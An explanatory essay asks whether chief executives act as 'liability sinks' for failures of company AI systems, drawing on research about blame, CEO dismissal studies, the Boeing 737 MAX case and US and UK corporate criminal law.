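# The chief executive as liability sink, and who can be held accountable when a company's AI system fails

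## What does it mean to call a chief executive a liability sink?

A liability sink is a person who takes the blame or bears the legal consequences for an outcome that other people, or a machine, largely produced. The chief executive of a large company seems to fit this description, because he or she makes only a small share of the decisions made in the company's name, yet shareholders, newspapers and legislators tend to want that one person to answer for serious failures. Some people even say that taking the blame is part of the chief executive's job.

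Artificial intelligence has given this idea a practical use. If software can plan strategy, set budgets and manage staff, a company's owners may ask why they still pay a human to run it. A common answer is that somebody has to take the consequences, since nobody can sue, sack or imprison a computer. People who argue this way often cite a line from a 1979 IBM training manual, "a computer can never be held accountable". *AI Can't Be Accountable, So We Must Be*, a 2026 blog post about a software firm that lost its production data while using AI tools, calls the line truer today than when IBM wrote it.

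Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

1. When a company's decisions harm people or break the law, somebody has to answer for it. A claimant must have someone to sue, a board someone to dismiss and a court someone to imprison.
2. The company cannot do all of this answering itself. A court can fine it but cannot jail it.
3. The chief executive is the person who in fact bears these consequences.
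4. An AI system cannot bear them.
5. If an AI system did the chief executive's work, no other human could bear them instead.

If all five hold, an AI system cannot take over the role, however capable it is. The economist Anton Korinek told Colvin (2023), in *A.I. might have what it takes to replace the C-suite*, that it will eventually be possible to automate everything chief executives do. Someone can accept that forecast and still hold that the chief executive has to be human.

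Popular versions of the argument usually leave premise 5 unstated, although the conclusion fails without it. Charles Elson, a corporate governance specialist whom Colvin interviewed, pointed out that American incorporation laws require a board of directors but not a chief executive. Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, requires every director to be a human being, and the British Companies Act 2006 requires at least one to be. A board that handed the chief executive's work to an AI system would therefore still leave humans at the top, and a defender of the argument has to explain why those humans could not be held accountable instead. One partial reply is that some duties attach to the executive post. Colvin notes that the chief executive and the chief financial officer of a publicly traded American company must sign a statement that its annual report contains no material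 falsehood. If an AI system replaced the chief executive, regulators would have to decide whose signature to accept instead.

Premise 3 is a factual claim and could be false. Someone who thinks chief executives rarely face consequences for their companies' failures may still want them to. That view supports changing the law, but it gives no reason to think the present job is safe from automation.

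### Where the phrase comes from

The term "liability sink" was applied to clinicians in medicine, by analogy with a heat sink, the component that takes up unwanted heat from a system. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) describes how hospitals typically use AI. An algorithm processes a patient's electronic records and produces a recommendation, such as starting a diabetic patient on insulin, and a clinician either accepts it or makes a different decision. Guidance from the National Health Service in England requires a healthcare professional to take the final decision, and warns that the law may hold that person accountable for it. But the clinician did not help build the system and may not know, for instance, that it is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds. Automation bias, the tendency to credit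 a machine with more intelligence than it has, makes the recommendation even harder to overrule.

Lawton and colleagues argue that the cost of proof under English law would lead a patient to sue the clinician rather than the software company. A claim against the developer would normally be for product liability, and the patient would have to identify a defect in an opaque system and pay experts to demonstrate it. The governing statute, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, appears not to count software as a product unless it comes with hardware. Courts applying it assess a product as it was when supplied, which leaves out later updates. The European directive behind the statute had the same weakness, but the EU has since replaced it with one that covers software. An ordinary negligence claim against the clinician is easier to establish and needs less evidence. It also brings in the hospital through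 vicarious liability, an employer's liability for wrongs its employees commit in their work, and the hospital can afford to pay. A clinician who loses may in theory recover a contribution from the developer, but would have to prove the same defect the patient would have had to prove, and the developer may have excluded any such claim by contract.

In this account, the hospital usually pays, while the clinician bears the finding of fault and the distress that goes with it. A chief executive could likewise take the blame without bearing the financial cost. The account is a warning, based on legal doctrine, about where claims will probably go, rather than a count of past claims. Lawton, who heads clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, described himself in the article's declaration of interests as "a potential liability sink".

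Behind the phrase lies an older idea from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. A moral crumple zone is the human operator who takes the blame for an automated system that he or she barely controlled. The crumple zone of a car protects the driver; this one, Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued, protects the good name of the technology at the operator's expense. (Elish had posted a first version in 2016.)

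Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level, so they relied on an auxiliary tank that still looked full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble but had kept the reactor running. Less than two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times blamed it primarily on "human error", a phrase that Elish observes generally refers to operators' mistakes and excludes designers'.

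The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed all 228 people on board, shows another way that blame can fall on a human. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the confused pilots stalled the aircraft. Under the certification rules, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. A handover that people predictably manage badly therefore does not count as a fault in the machine, which leaves only the pilot to blame.

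Elish does not claim that this always happens. When the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine of the 1980s, gave six patients massive overdoses, the manufacturer took the blame. Elish says this was because the public heard about the accidents nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced the fault to the software, and because the technicians could not have known that anything was wrong. Operators are more likely to be blamed when the news breaks at once and they could, in theory, have stepped in. Both were true of the safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Elish is writing about public perceptions of blame and expressly leaves legal liability aside.

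According to Elish and to Lawton and colleagues, blame moves down the hierarchy to whoever works closest to the machine. Sometimes it falls instead on whoever is closest to the victim. MIT Technology Review's *When algorithms mess up, the nearest human gets the blame* (2019) opens with a Hong Kong tycoon who lost more than $20 million on an automated investment platform and blamed the man who had sold it to him. A chief executive is about as far from the machine as anyone in the company, so if blame usually moves downward, premise 3 is doubtful.

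The economist Dan Davies uses a similar-sounding phrase, "accountability sink", for nearly the opposite situation. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (Davies, 2024), it means an arrangement in which responsibility disappears because a rule book or system made the decision and nobody can be asked to answer for it. Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, a reading note on the book, gives the example of a hotel where an executive cuts the cleaning staff to improve the accounts. When a guest later arrives to find no room ready, the clerk can offer a voucher but cannot restore the cleaners, and the complaint never reaches the executive. Davies considers this loss of feedback essential, because a sink works by preventing the experience of people affected by a decision from changing how the system operates.

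Davies came to the subject while writing an earlier book on financial fraud, when he wanted to know why bankers were not going to jail after the financial crisis. He concluded that prosecutors' reluctance to take on powerful interests was not the basic problem. In a later newsletter post, *the plurality of accountability (sinks)*, he says that managers build some of these sinks on purpose to protect themselves, while others are a by-product of making decisions on an industrial scale. Both kinds are a problem for premise 3, because they often protect the people at the top of a large organisation.

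Some writers confuse the two phrases and call the radiologist who signs off a machine's readings, and takes the blame for its mistakes, an accountability sink. That is wrong in Davies's sense, because everyone knows whom to blame. The confusion is understandable, because the two often occur together. For example, an airline passenger who loses a seat to a priority rule shouts at the gate attendant, who takes the anger but can change nothing, while the managers who wrote the rule hear none of it.

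### Stretching the phrase to chief executives

Calling a chief executive a "liability sink" extends the term, and the usage is mostly informal. It appears in forum threads and blog posts about replacing executives with AI, and much less in legal scholarship. The best statement of the idea by a named author comes from the software engineer Kyle Kingsbury, in an instalment of his essay series *The Future of Everything Is Lies, I Guess* (2026) about the new jobs that AI may create. The programmer Simon Willison reposted a passage from it on 15 April (Willison, 2026). Kingsbury wonders why chief executives and board members have been so ready to cite AI when they dismiss staff, apparently without fearing for their own jobs. He suggests that part of the reason is that these roles involve "dangling a warm body over the maws of the legal system" and of public opinion. He argues that a court can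 fine a company that uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, but "only humans can apologize or go to jail".

That sentence covers premises 2 and 4, but Kingsbury gives no figures on how often executives do either thing. He describes the series in its introduction as polemic and as "neither balanced nor complete". Most of the passage is about people lower down, whom he calls "meat shields": the reviewers Meta hires to check automated moderation, lawyers whom courts penalise for filing material an LLM made up, and subcontractors whom a company can conveniently disown.

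His own example does not fit either theory neatly, because blame went to the people at both ends of the chain and not to those in between. In 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times published a 64-page summer supplement containing material that an LLM had made up. The newspaper had bought it from King Features, a Hearst syndication company, which had subcontracted all of it to a freelancer, Marco Buscaglia. Two people apologised: Buscaglia, who had used the LLM, and Melissa Bell, the chief executive of the newspaper's parent. Kingsbury asks who the editors and managers between them were, and why none of them apologised too.

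The extension to chief executives also leaves out the clinician's limited control over the system, which is why Lawton and colleagues object to the clinician's position. A chief executive may never have heard of the model that caused the harm, but can usually decide whether the company uses such models, how much it spends on testing them and who can stop a launch. A Working Library quotes what Davies calls the fundamental law of accountability, that people can be accountable for a decision exactly as far as they can change it. By that standard, a chief executive may deserve blame for a flawed algorithm that it would be unjust to place on a clinician. Calling both of them sinks suggests that both are taking somebody else's punishment, which needs to be shown each time for a chief executive.

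### The company, its officers and the law

A company is a legal person, separate from the people who own and run it. It can own property, sign contracts, owe money and stand trial in its own name. It has this status because lawmakers granted it. *The Legality of Generative AI Part 2*, an article from the Colorado Bar Association, explains that American law normally presumes that only humans hold rights, and that other entities hold them where the law expressly makes an exception. Lawyers call a company's own liability "entity liability" and a named individual's liability "personal liability".

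Limited liability follows from this separation. If the company cannot pay its debts, the shareholders lose only what they invested. The House of Lords applied the principle in *Salomon v Salomon* in 1897, when it refused to make a boot manufacturer pay the debts of his insolvent company, even though he held nearly all its shares. Limited liability protects shareholders from the company's debts. It does not protect an officer who personally commits a fraud or injures somebody, although people often think it shields management.

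An officer, such as the chief executive, manages the company. A director sits on the board, which appoints and supervises the officers. One person can be both. Directors have to inform themselves before they decide, and *AI & The Business Judgment Rule* (Helleringer and Möslein, 2025) notes that failing to do so is grounds for liability, but that most legal systems shield directors from liability for decisions that merely turn out badly. Directors who study an AI strategy properly and approve it in good faith will usually not be liable, even if it proves ruinous.

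Suppose a company sells a heater controlled by software, and one night the software starts a fire. The homeowner can bring a civil claim for money or a court order, based on either negligence or strict liability. For negligence, the homeowner must show that the company owed a duty to take care, fell short of what a reasonable manufacturer would have done, and so caused the damage. Under strict liability, the homeowner does not have to prove fault, but generally has to prove that the heater was defective and that the defect caused the fire. The company cannot defend itself by showing that everyone there was careful. In either case the homeowner only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, a standard that English lawyers call the balance of probabilities and American lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence.

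In a prosecution, by contrast, the state seeks punishment and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Most crimes also require mens rea, a guilty state of mind such as intent, knowledge or recklessness (consciously taking an unreasonable risk). An engineer who made an honest mistake in the heater's code has probably committed no crime, but a chief executive who read the test reports, understood that the heaters would catch fire and shipped them anyway may well have committed one. In a large company, the usual situation falls between these two. One department knew about the fault, another approved the launch, and the chief executive knew neither fact. Some offences, many of them in food, drug and environmental law, do not require mens rea, or require it for only part of the offence.

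So the company can owe the homeowner money for the fire even if nobody is guilty of a crime. People who say that someone must be "liable" often mean both that someone must owe money and that someone must be guilty of a crime.

### Four meanings of "accountable"

The word "accountable" is looser still. It covers at least four things, and the argument about chief executives slides from one to another.

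Being accountable can mean having to explain. A Working Library takes from the safety researcher Sidney Dekker the idea that an account is something a person tells about how the thing happened, who took part, and why the decision looked sensible at the time. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, writing about computers in 1996, called this answerability and named four obstacles to it. Too many people work on a program for any one of them to be responsible for the result; everyone treats bugs as inevitable; people blame the computer; and firms own software without accepting liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) applied the same four obstacles to machine learning and argued that these systems add new difficulties. A chief executive is not especially well placed to give such an account, since he or she often learns what happened from a subordinate's memo. An AI system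 can at least produce words that read like an account. Kingsbury imagines one at a congressional hearing, itemising the sixty-five million dollars it embezzled. But it is hard to know whether the words describe what drove its behaviour, and he expects courts, companies and journalists to employ people who work that out from a model's inputs, outputs and internal states.

An apology is similar to an explanation but requires more. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, hold that an apology expresses remorse, takes responsibility and repairs trust, and that a chatbot which prints "I'm sorry" is echoing what humans say. If they are right, Kingsbury's claim about apologies stands, but it does not single out chief executives, since Buscaglia's apology was as real as Bell's.

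Accountability can also mean compensating the people harmed, and the case for requiring a human is weakest here. *People vs AI* (Dillinger, 2025), a post to a cryptography mailing list, reproduces an exchange in which one side argues that liability requires specific, identifiable human beings. Jerry Leichter replies that it requires only a pot of money, and that corporations, which are not human, run up debts all the time. Leichter is plainly right about compensation, because someone whose house has burned down does better with a claim against the manufacturer or its insurer than with one against the chief executive's savings.

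The human matters most when accountability means punishment. Prison works only on a person, and Kingsbury says consequences motivate humans in a way they don't motivate an LLM. But however much the public wants somebody in prison, the prosecutor has to prove the offence against that individual, including mens rea where the offence requires it. That becomes harder the further a chief executive is from the decision.

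Finally, accountability can mean correcting the fault, which requires the power to change whatever caused it. Dismissal is partly correction and partly punishment. In *Why don't LLMs replace bosses instead of engineers?*, an August 2025 thread on the forum Hacker News, one commenter asks what would follow a disastrous decision by an LLM chief executive. The company could remove the people who chose the model and switch to another, but the commenter doubts that this would satisfy those hurt by the decision. It probably would not satisfy them as punishment, but it might correct the fault rather well, and better than some human departures do. A chief executive can resign over a faulty AI system while the successor leaves it running on the same instructions. The public then has someone to blame, and the pressure to repair the system fades, which is the effect that Davies ascribes to an accountability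 sink.

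## Why does blame for a company's failures gather at the chief executive?

Long before any company used AI, boards were dismissing chief executives over failures to which hundreds of other people had contributed. The same pattern held in 2023, when the head of the driverless-taxi company Cruise resigned after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. This happens partly because outsiders can seldom work out who else contributed. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a policy in so many ways that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it, but large companies have the same difficulty.

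Suppose a software-controlled heater starts a fire. One engineer wrote the temperature code, another company supplied the sensor, a manager shortened the tests, and a committee approved the launch. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* quotes Nissenbaum's observation that the most visible cause of a mishap is often not where people made the decisions. Machine learning adds more contributors, such as the people who chose the training data or another company that trained the model the product is built on. The homeowner cannot see who did any of this, but can easily look up the chief executive's name.

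Thompson thinks people usually get around the problem by blaming whoever is at the top, or by blaming the organisation as a whole and so nobody in particular. He thinks both distort responsibility. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014), he adds that when a leader ritually "takes responsibility", the search for other people at fault often stops. If so, a resignation can protect the colleagues who stay. This is his observation about organisations, chiefly political ones, and he gives no count of how often it happens.

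There are also respectable reasons to hold the chief executive accountable. A chief executive, unlike a test engineer, has the power to change how the company works. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* points out that a society may make someone accountable who did not directly cause the harm, because of that person's rank, wealth or ability to explain what happened. Pay is another reason. The head of a large American company earns much of his or her pay in shares and options, which gain value when the whole market rises, regardless of what the executive did. Someone who keeps the gains from good luck has little reason to complain about losing the job through bad luck. But this is an argument about fair terms of employment, and it would not justify a prison sentence.

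### The romance of leadership

People also seem to overestimate how much leaders cause. In 1985 the management scholars Meindl, Ehrlich and Dukerich named this tendency "the romance of leadership". *The Romance Lives On*, by Bligh and Schyns, summarises the three experiments behind it. Participants read about an event at an organisation and judged what had caused its outcome. When the outcome was extremely good or extremely bad, they were more likely to attribute it to the leader than to subordinates or outside events, even though these were equally likely explanations. On this account, people will overrate the chief executive's part in a disaster.

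A later experiment suggests that the bias is lopsided. Bligh and Schyns report that Gibson and Schroeder found in 2003 that observers placed more blame for failures on senior managers than on junior employees, but did not give senior managers more credit for successes. Observers also blamed a group less than an individual, although only the label differed. A company that attributes a failure to "the product team" may therefore attract less anger than one that names the team's head.

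This seems to conflict with Elish's finding that blame moves down to the operator. But Gibson and Schroeder found their effect particularly where the cause was ambiguous, whereas in Elish's cases the public could picture a pilot or safety driver with a hand near the controls. Observers probably blame people higher in the hierarchy when they can't identify who caused the failure, and blame the operator when someone was obviously operating the machine.

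One well-known extension of the theory has failed to replicate. In 1987 Meindl and Ehrlich gave 111 business students a fact sheet about a company and varied only the explanation for its performance. Students who read that the leadership was responsible rated the company as more profitable and less risky. In *The Romance of Leadership*, Hammond, Schyns and colleagues ran four studies, two of them close copies of the original, and did not find this effect. They did not retest the 1985 finding about whom people credit or blame, but their result is a reason for caution about the idea that investors value a company more highly simply because they believe in its leader.

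### What a dismissal tells investors

Replacing the chief executive is one of the few quick, visible ways a board can show that it has changed course. Redesigning a product or retraining a workforce takes years, and outsiders can't easily check the work. Connelly, Shook and colleagues (2021), presenting research first published in 2016, note that after misconduct, companies often fire the chief executive to restore investors' confidence, even when that person was not directly responsible.

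Whether replacing the chief executive reassures investors depends on how the board does it. In *Of Scapegoats and Signals*, Gangloff, Connelly and Shook (2015) examined successions at companies that had to correct materially false accounts. They used an event study, which measures how far a share price moves around an announcement beyond what the wider market would predict. By that measure, shares rose 3.85 percent when companies replaced the chief executive with an outsider. Investors reacted worst when the board appointed an interim chief executive or named no successor. According to the paper, a company could do well by making a scapegoat of the old chief executive or by signalling real change, but did less well with a compromise between the two.

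According to these results, investors reward convincing scapegoating, so a rising share price doesn't prove that the right person left.

Connelly and colleagues asked investors to judge similar choices in hypothetical cases, and separated failures of integrity from failures of competence. Investors welcomed an outside successor after either kind of failure. After an integrity failure, they disliked an inside successor but viewed an interim one favourably, whereas the event study found a bad reaction to interim appointments. The results may differ because people judge hypothetical companies differently from how they invest real money, or because false accounts are a special case.

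More recent work adds that the dismissal has to match the company's earlier explanation of the problem. Fortune (2023) describes a study that combined historical data on companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American shares, with an experiment using invented scenarios. Hersel, one of the researchers, says they found "pretty strong negative stock market reactions" when a company blamed an accounting problem on its move to a new digital system and then fired its chief financial officer weeks later. Presumably investors conclude that the first explanation was false.

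Dismissing a chief executive also damages the board's standing with shareholders. *CEO Turnover and Director Reputation* (2025), a study summary on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that directors involved in a forced departure later saw large and lasting increases in the votes shareholders withheld from them at re-elections. Its opening example is Intel's removal of Pat Gelsinger in December 2024. The finding challenges finance researchers' tendency to presume that forcing out an underperforming chief executive shows directors doing their job. Shareholders apparently read the dismissal as evidence that the board had also failed, so directors take some of the blame.

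### Do boards dismiss the right people?

Managers often lose their jobs when their company goes bankrupt. *How costly is corporate bankruptcy for top executives?* follows 342 large American companies that filed for Chapter 11, the court-supervised process for reorganising a company that cannot pay its debts, and finds that their chief executives left at a much higher rate than those at solvent companies. In *Managers of Financially Distressed Firms*, Khanna and Poulsen (1995) asked whether such managers deserve the blame. They compared what managers did in the three years before their companies filed for Chapter 11 with what managers did at a control group of companies that performed better. The two groups made very similar decisions, and on average investors did not regard either group's decisions as destroying value. On average, share prices also did not rise when the failing companies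 replaced their managers, whether with insiders or outsiders. Khanna and Poulsen concluded that managers who are blamed for financial distress are scapegoats.

The study supports a weaker conclusion, because two managers can both decide to close a factory and one can do it badly. Its method also detects announced decisions better than neglect, which is often what people accuse chief executives of. *Who's to blame?* (Amble, 2010) reports University of Iowa research that found managers of failed companies were less skilled than their peers. Both findings could be true if weak managers make ordinary decisions and carry them out poorly.

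The best-known evidence that boards misplace blame comes from Jenter and Kanaan (2015), in *CEO turnover and relative performance evaluation*. They collected 3,365 departures of chief executives at 3,042 companies between 1993 and 2009, and classified 875 of them as forced. They split each company's share performance into the part that its peers' performance predicted and the remainder. Boards took the first part into account, although a board judging only the individual should ignore it, because a chief executive has little control over an industry-wide slump. A fall in industry performance from the 90th percentile to the 10th doubled the probability of a forced departure.

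Jenter and Kanaan found, however, that the effect was concentrated among chief executives who were already doing worse than their peers, and that bad times made little difference to those who were outperforming. Slumps seem mostly to lead to the dismissal of underperformers who would have kept their jobs in a better year.

The result also does not prove that boards make mistakes. The published article treats error as one possibility among several. An earlier draft, quoted in *Governance and CEO Turnover* (Fisman et al., 2014), did say that boards "make systematic mistakes in attributing performance", and Fisman et al. suggest that pressure from shareholders may cause such errors. But a downturn may also reveal weaknesses that good times hide, or call for skills the present chief executive lacks, and a board can replace someone who lacks those skills without blaming them for the downturn.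 *CEO Turnover in a Competitive Assignment Framework* (Eisfeldt and Kuhnen, 2010) presents a model in which dismissals that track the industry's fortunes are efficient for this sort of reason.

Fee, Hadlock and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Models of CEO Turnover*, dispute the finding itself. Companies rarely admit to firing a chief executive, so researchers rely on press reports and, failing those, on age. Under a common rule, a departure usually counts as forced if the executive is under 60 and voluntary otherwise. Journalists may be more likely to call a departure forced when results are poor, which would by itself produce a link between poor results and dismissal in the data. Fee and colleagues tried several ways of classifying departures and measuring returns, including measures that give less weight to extreme years. They found a link between dismissal and the company's own performance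 in every version, but a separate effect of the industry's performance in very few. They conclude that blaming chief executives for bad luck is "rare or non-existent". Jenter and Lewellen (2020) also question how departures are classified, arguing that counting only openly forced exits understates how many departures bad performance causes.

The evidence that boards punish bad luck is weaker than the main 2015 result suggests. Both studies also look only at share returns. An industry slump is a different kind of bad luck from a subordinate's fraud or a defective product, and neither study tests whether boards dismiss chief executives over fraud or defects.

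There is some direct evidence that dismissals help companies. *Managerial Succession and Firm Performance* (Huson, Malatesta and Parrino, 2002) found that companies' accounting results, relative to those of other companies, deteriorated before a change of chief executive and improved afterwards. They improved more when the successor came from outside. This pattern is consistent with the old chief executive having been part of the problem, but it would look roughly the same if boards acted at the low point of a bad run, since unusually poor accounting results tend to return towards normal anyway.

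### Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. On each flight, control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because one faulty sensor was giving it a wrong reading.

Many people had shaped the aircraft. Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 under an earlier chief executive, James McNerney. Its engineers later made MCAS more powerful but left it dependent on a single sensor. The Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator, had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, and it agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

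Two senior Boeing executives lost their jobs in 2019. Kevin McAllister, the head of the commercial aircraft division, left in October, and the board forced out the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, on 23 December. Muilenburg received no severance and forfeited shares worth about $14.6 million, but he kept about $62 million in stock and pension benefits he was already entitled to. His successor, David Calhoun, had been on the board since 2009, before the 737 MAX existed.

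Prosecutors brought criminal charges against Boeing and one former employee, but not against Muilenburg. In January 2021 they charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States and agreed to defer the case as part of a $2.5 billion settlement. They later decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a federal judge in Texas rejected the plea deal in December 2024. The prosecutors then made a new agreement that required no plea, and in November 2025 the judge dismissed the charge at their request, over the objections of victims' families. They also prosecuted Mark Forkner, formerly chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, whom they accused of deceiving the Federal Aviation Administration about MCAS. His lawyers called him a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022. Muilenburg paid $1 million to settle the Securities and Exchange Commission's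 claim that he had misled investors, without admitting it.

Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, suggests a way to judge whether Muilenburg was a scapegoat too. He asks whether a person's acts or omissions helped to cause the outcome, and whether that person acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He also recommends describing the outcome narrowly. Even if nobody is the cause of "the environmental harm from an oil spill", somebody may well have caused the failure to take the usual precautions at one well. An executive who pleads ignorance can be at fault without having foreseen the particular mistake, if he or she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, as they are when staff have strong incentives to finish quickly.

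This test gives different results for the two crashes. Muilenburg became chief executive in July 2015, when much of the aircraft's design was settled, although he had been Boeing's president and chief operating officer since the end of 2013. The case against him over the Lion Air crash is therefore mostly about the priorities he set or left in place, such as the pressure to keep costs down and deliver on time. The case over the Ethiopian crash is more specific. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, an internal Boeing review after the first crash had identified MCAS as a safety issue, and Boeing had begun to redesign it. Muilenburg nevertheless approved a press release that described the aircraft as being as safe as any that had ever flown. The aircraft was still in service more than three months later, when the second crash happened. Because he had the authority to press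 for a grounding, it is hard to describe him as taking somebody else's punishment.

### Telling a scapegoat from a culprit

Someone can deserve dismissal and still be a scapegoat, if the dismissal lets others at fault escape notice. Establishing that the person deserved dismissal takes different evidence from establishing that the dismissal shielded others.

To judge whether the chief executive deserved the blame, an investigator would want dated records showing which warnings reached the office, what the bonus scheme rewarded, and which requests for time or money the chief executive refused. Researchers who wanted to know whether dismissals help companies in general would need to compare companies that dismissed their chief executive with similar companies that kept theirs after the same kind of failure. If the improvement that Huson and colleagues found appeared equally in both groups,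 the dismissals probably achieved little. Even a careful comparison would leave some doubt, because nobody can assign dismissals at random and boards presumably fire the chief executives they already think are worst.

Whether others escaped accountability becomes clearer after the chief executive leaves. It depends on whether the board kept investigating, whether the managers and directors who approved the decision stayed, and above all whether the practice that caused the harm continued. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not reinstalled the bolts that held it. The fault was unrelated to MCAS and does not show that the board was wrong to remove Muilenburg, but it suggests that replacing him had not fixed the way Boeing built aircraft. In March 2024 his successor, Calhoun, announced that he would step down too.

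## When does criminal law reach the company, and when does it reach the chief executive?

In the Boeing case, prosecutors charged the company and one of its pilots but not the chief executive. American criminal law makes that outcome easy to reach, because one employee's crime is often enough to convict the company, whereas convicting the chief executive usually takes proof of what he or she personally knew and did. English courts, by contrast, could for a long time rarely convict a large company of a serious offence, because almost nobody who worked there was senior enough to count as the company.

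### Convicting a company in America

A company has no mind, so when an offence requires mens rea, a court needs a rule for whose state of mind counts as the company's. Smith (2022), a law professor at Notre Dame, notes that under traditional common law, companies lacked the free will that a crime requires and could be guilty only of public nuisance and a few minor offences.

The modern federal rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909). The railroad had published a rate of 23 cents per 100 pounds for carrying sugar from New York to Detroit. Its traffic managers agreed by letter to refund five cents of that to stop a Detroit dealer from shipping by water. The Elkins Act of 1903 prohibited such rebates. The trial court fined the assistant traffic manager, Fred Pomeroy, $1,000 on each of six counts and the railroad $18,000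 on each, or $108,000 in all.

The railroad's lawyers argued that fining a company takes money from every shareholder, and so punishes the innocent for the guilty. The justices upheld the conviction. They applied to crime the reasoning that already made companies vicariously liable in civil cases, observing that companies carried on most interstate commerce. Smith objects that they did not try to reconcile the borrowed rule with the established principles of criminal law.

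To convict a company in federal court, the prosecutor has to show that an employee committed the offence within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The employee's rank does not matter, and the company can be guilty even if the employee disobeyed explicit instructions, which the Heritage Foundation's *Rethinking Vicarious Criminal Liability* criticises. A good compliance programme is not a defence, though it may persuade a prosecutor not to bring charges or a judge to reduce the fine. Many American states have narrower rules, under which a company is guilty of a serious crime only if its board or a senior manager authorised or recklessly tolerated it.

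*United States v. Bank of New England*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1987, is the leading case on convicting a company when no single employee knew enough to be guilty. On 31 occasions a customer had withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash, each time by presenting several smaller cheques at once. The bank had not reported these withdrawals, though banks had to report any of that size. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew, so if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement and a colleague knew another, the bank knew both. The jury convicted, the judge fined the bank $1.24 million, and the appeals court approved the instruction.

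Lawyers call this the collective-knowledge theory. It allowed the jury to add together facts known to different employees, but not to combine their thoughts into an intention that none of them had. The offence had to be wilful, and the jury could find wilfulness in the bank's flagrant indifference to its duty to report. Some later courts have been wary of going that far. In 2010, in a civil case about false claims for public money, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to let the government prove a company's state of mind by pooling its employees' knowledge.

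In the heater example, the theory could let a jury combine what the two departments knew and find that the company "knew" it was shipping a dangerous product, even though no individual did. But a prosecutor cannot use the theory against the chief executive, because it attributes the combined knowledge only to the company.

### The English rule and its replacement

English courts took a narrower approach, called the identification doctrine. For an offence requiring mens rea, they attributed to a company only the acts and thoughts of the few people who represented its "directing mind and will", according to HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability*.

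The standard authority is *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd v Nattrass*, which the House of Lords decided in 1971. A Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price and then ran out of the cheaper packs. An assistant put out packs at the full price, and the shop manager failed to notice. Tesco had a defence if the offence was the fault of "another person" and the company itself had taken proper care. The Lords held that the shop manager was another person. Only the board, the managing director and perhaps a few others with full delegated control could count as Tesco itself, and they had set up a reasonable system of supervision.

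The doctrine was hard on small companies and generous to large ones. The owner of a five-person firm usually makes its decisions, so the owner's crime is the firm's too. In a bank, authority is divided among committees. In 2018 the High Court refused to revive fraud charges against Barclays over the way it raised money from Qatar in 2008, because even the chief executive had not had full authority over the deals. The alleged dishonesty of the most senior employee was therefore not the bank's. (The courts later cleared the executives as well.)

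Parliament has since widened the test twice. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 made a company guilty, from 26 December 2023, of fraud, bribery and other listed economic crimes if a "senior manager" committed them while acting within his or her authority. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, in force since 29 June 2026, applies the same test to every criminal offence. According to Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the section passed through Parliament quietly and without amendment. The old doctrine remains available as an alternative.

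A senior manager is anyone, whatever their job title, who plays a significant part in running the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in deciding how to run them. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) suggests that the definition could include regional managers, heads of divisions and senior project managers. A manager can be acting within the scope of the job without having permission to break the law. For example, a finance chief who deliberately misstates the accounts is acting within that scope, because making statements about the accounts is part of the job.

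Section 250 also gives the company no defence that it tried to prevent the crime, unlike the separate British offences of failing to prevent bribery and failing to prevent fraud. The company doesn't have to benefit from the crime either. Osborne Clarke, a law firm, warns its clients that if a senior manager diverts company money into a private account, the company could in principle be guilty of that fraud, even though it was the victim. This is the worst case, and a prosecutor would be very unlikely to consider such a charge in the public interest. When the firm wrote in July 2026, prosecutors had not brought a case even under the earlier 2023 version, so no court had yet decided how large a part of a business is "substantial".

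The British rule is still narrower than the American one, because section 250 does not make a company guilty of a junior employee's crime. Both rules attribute a human offender's guilt to the company, so they are hard to apply when an AI agent carried out the act.

An organisation can be convicted under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 even if no individual is guilty. It commits the offence if the way it managed or organised its activities caused a death and amounted to a gross breach of a duty of care. The way senior managers ran those activities must be a substantial element of the breach, but a jury can consider their conduct together. An individual cannot be convicted of the offence or of aiding it, though a director whose own gross negligence killed someone can still be charged with ordinary manslaughter.

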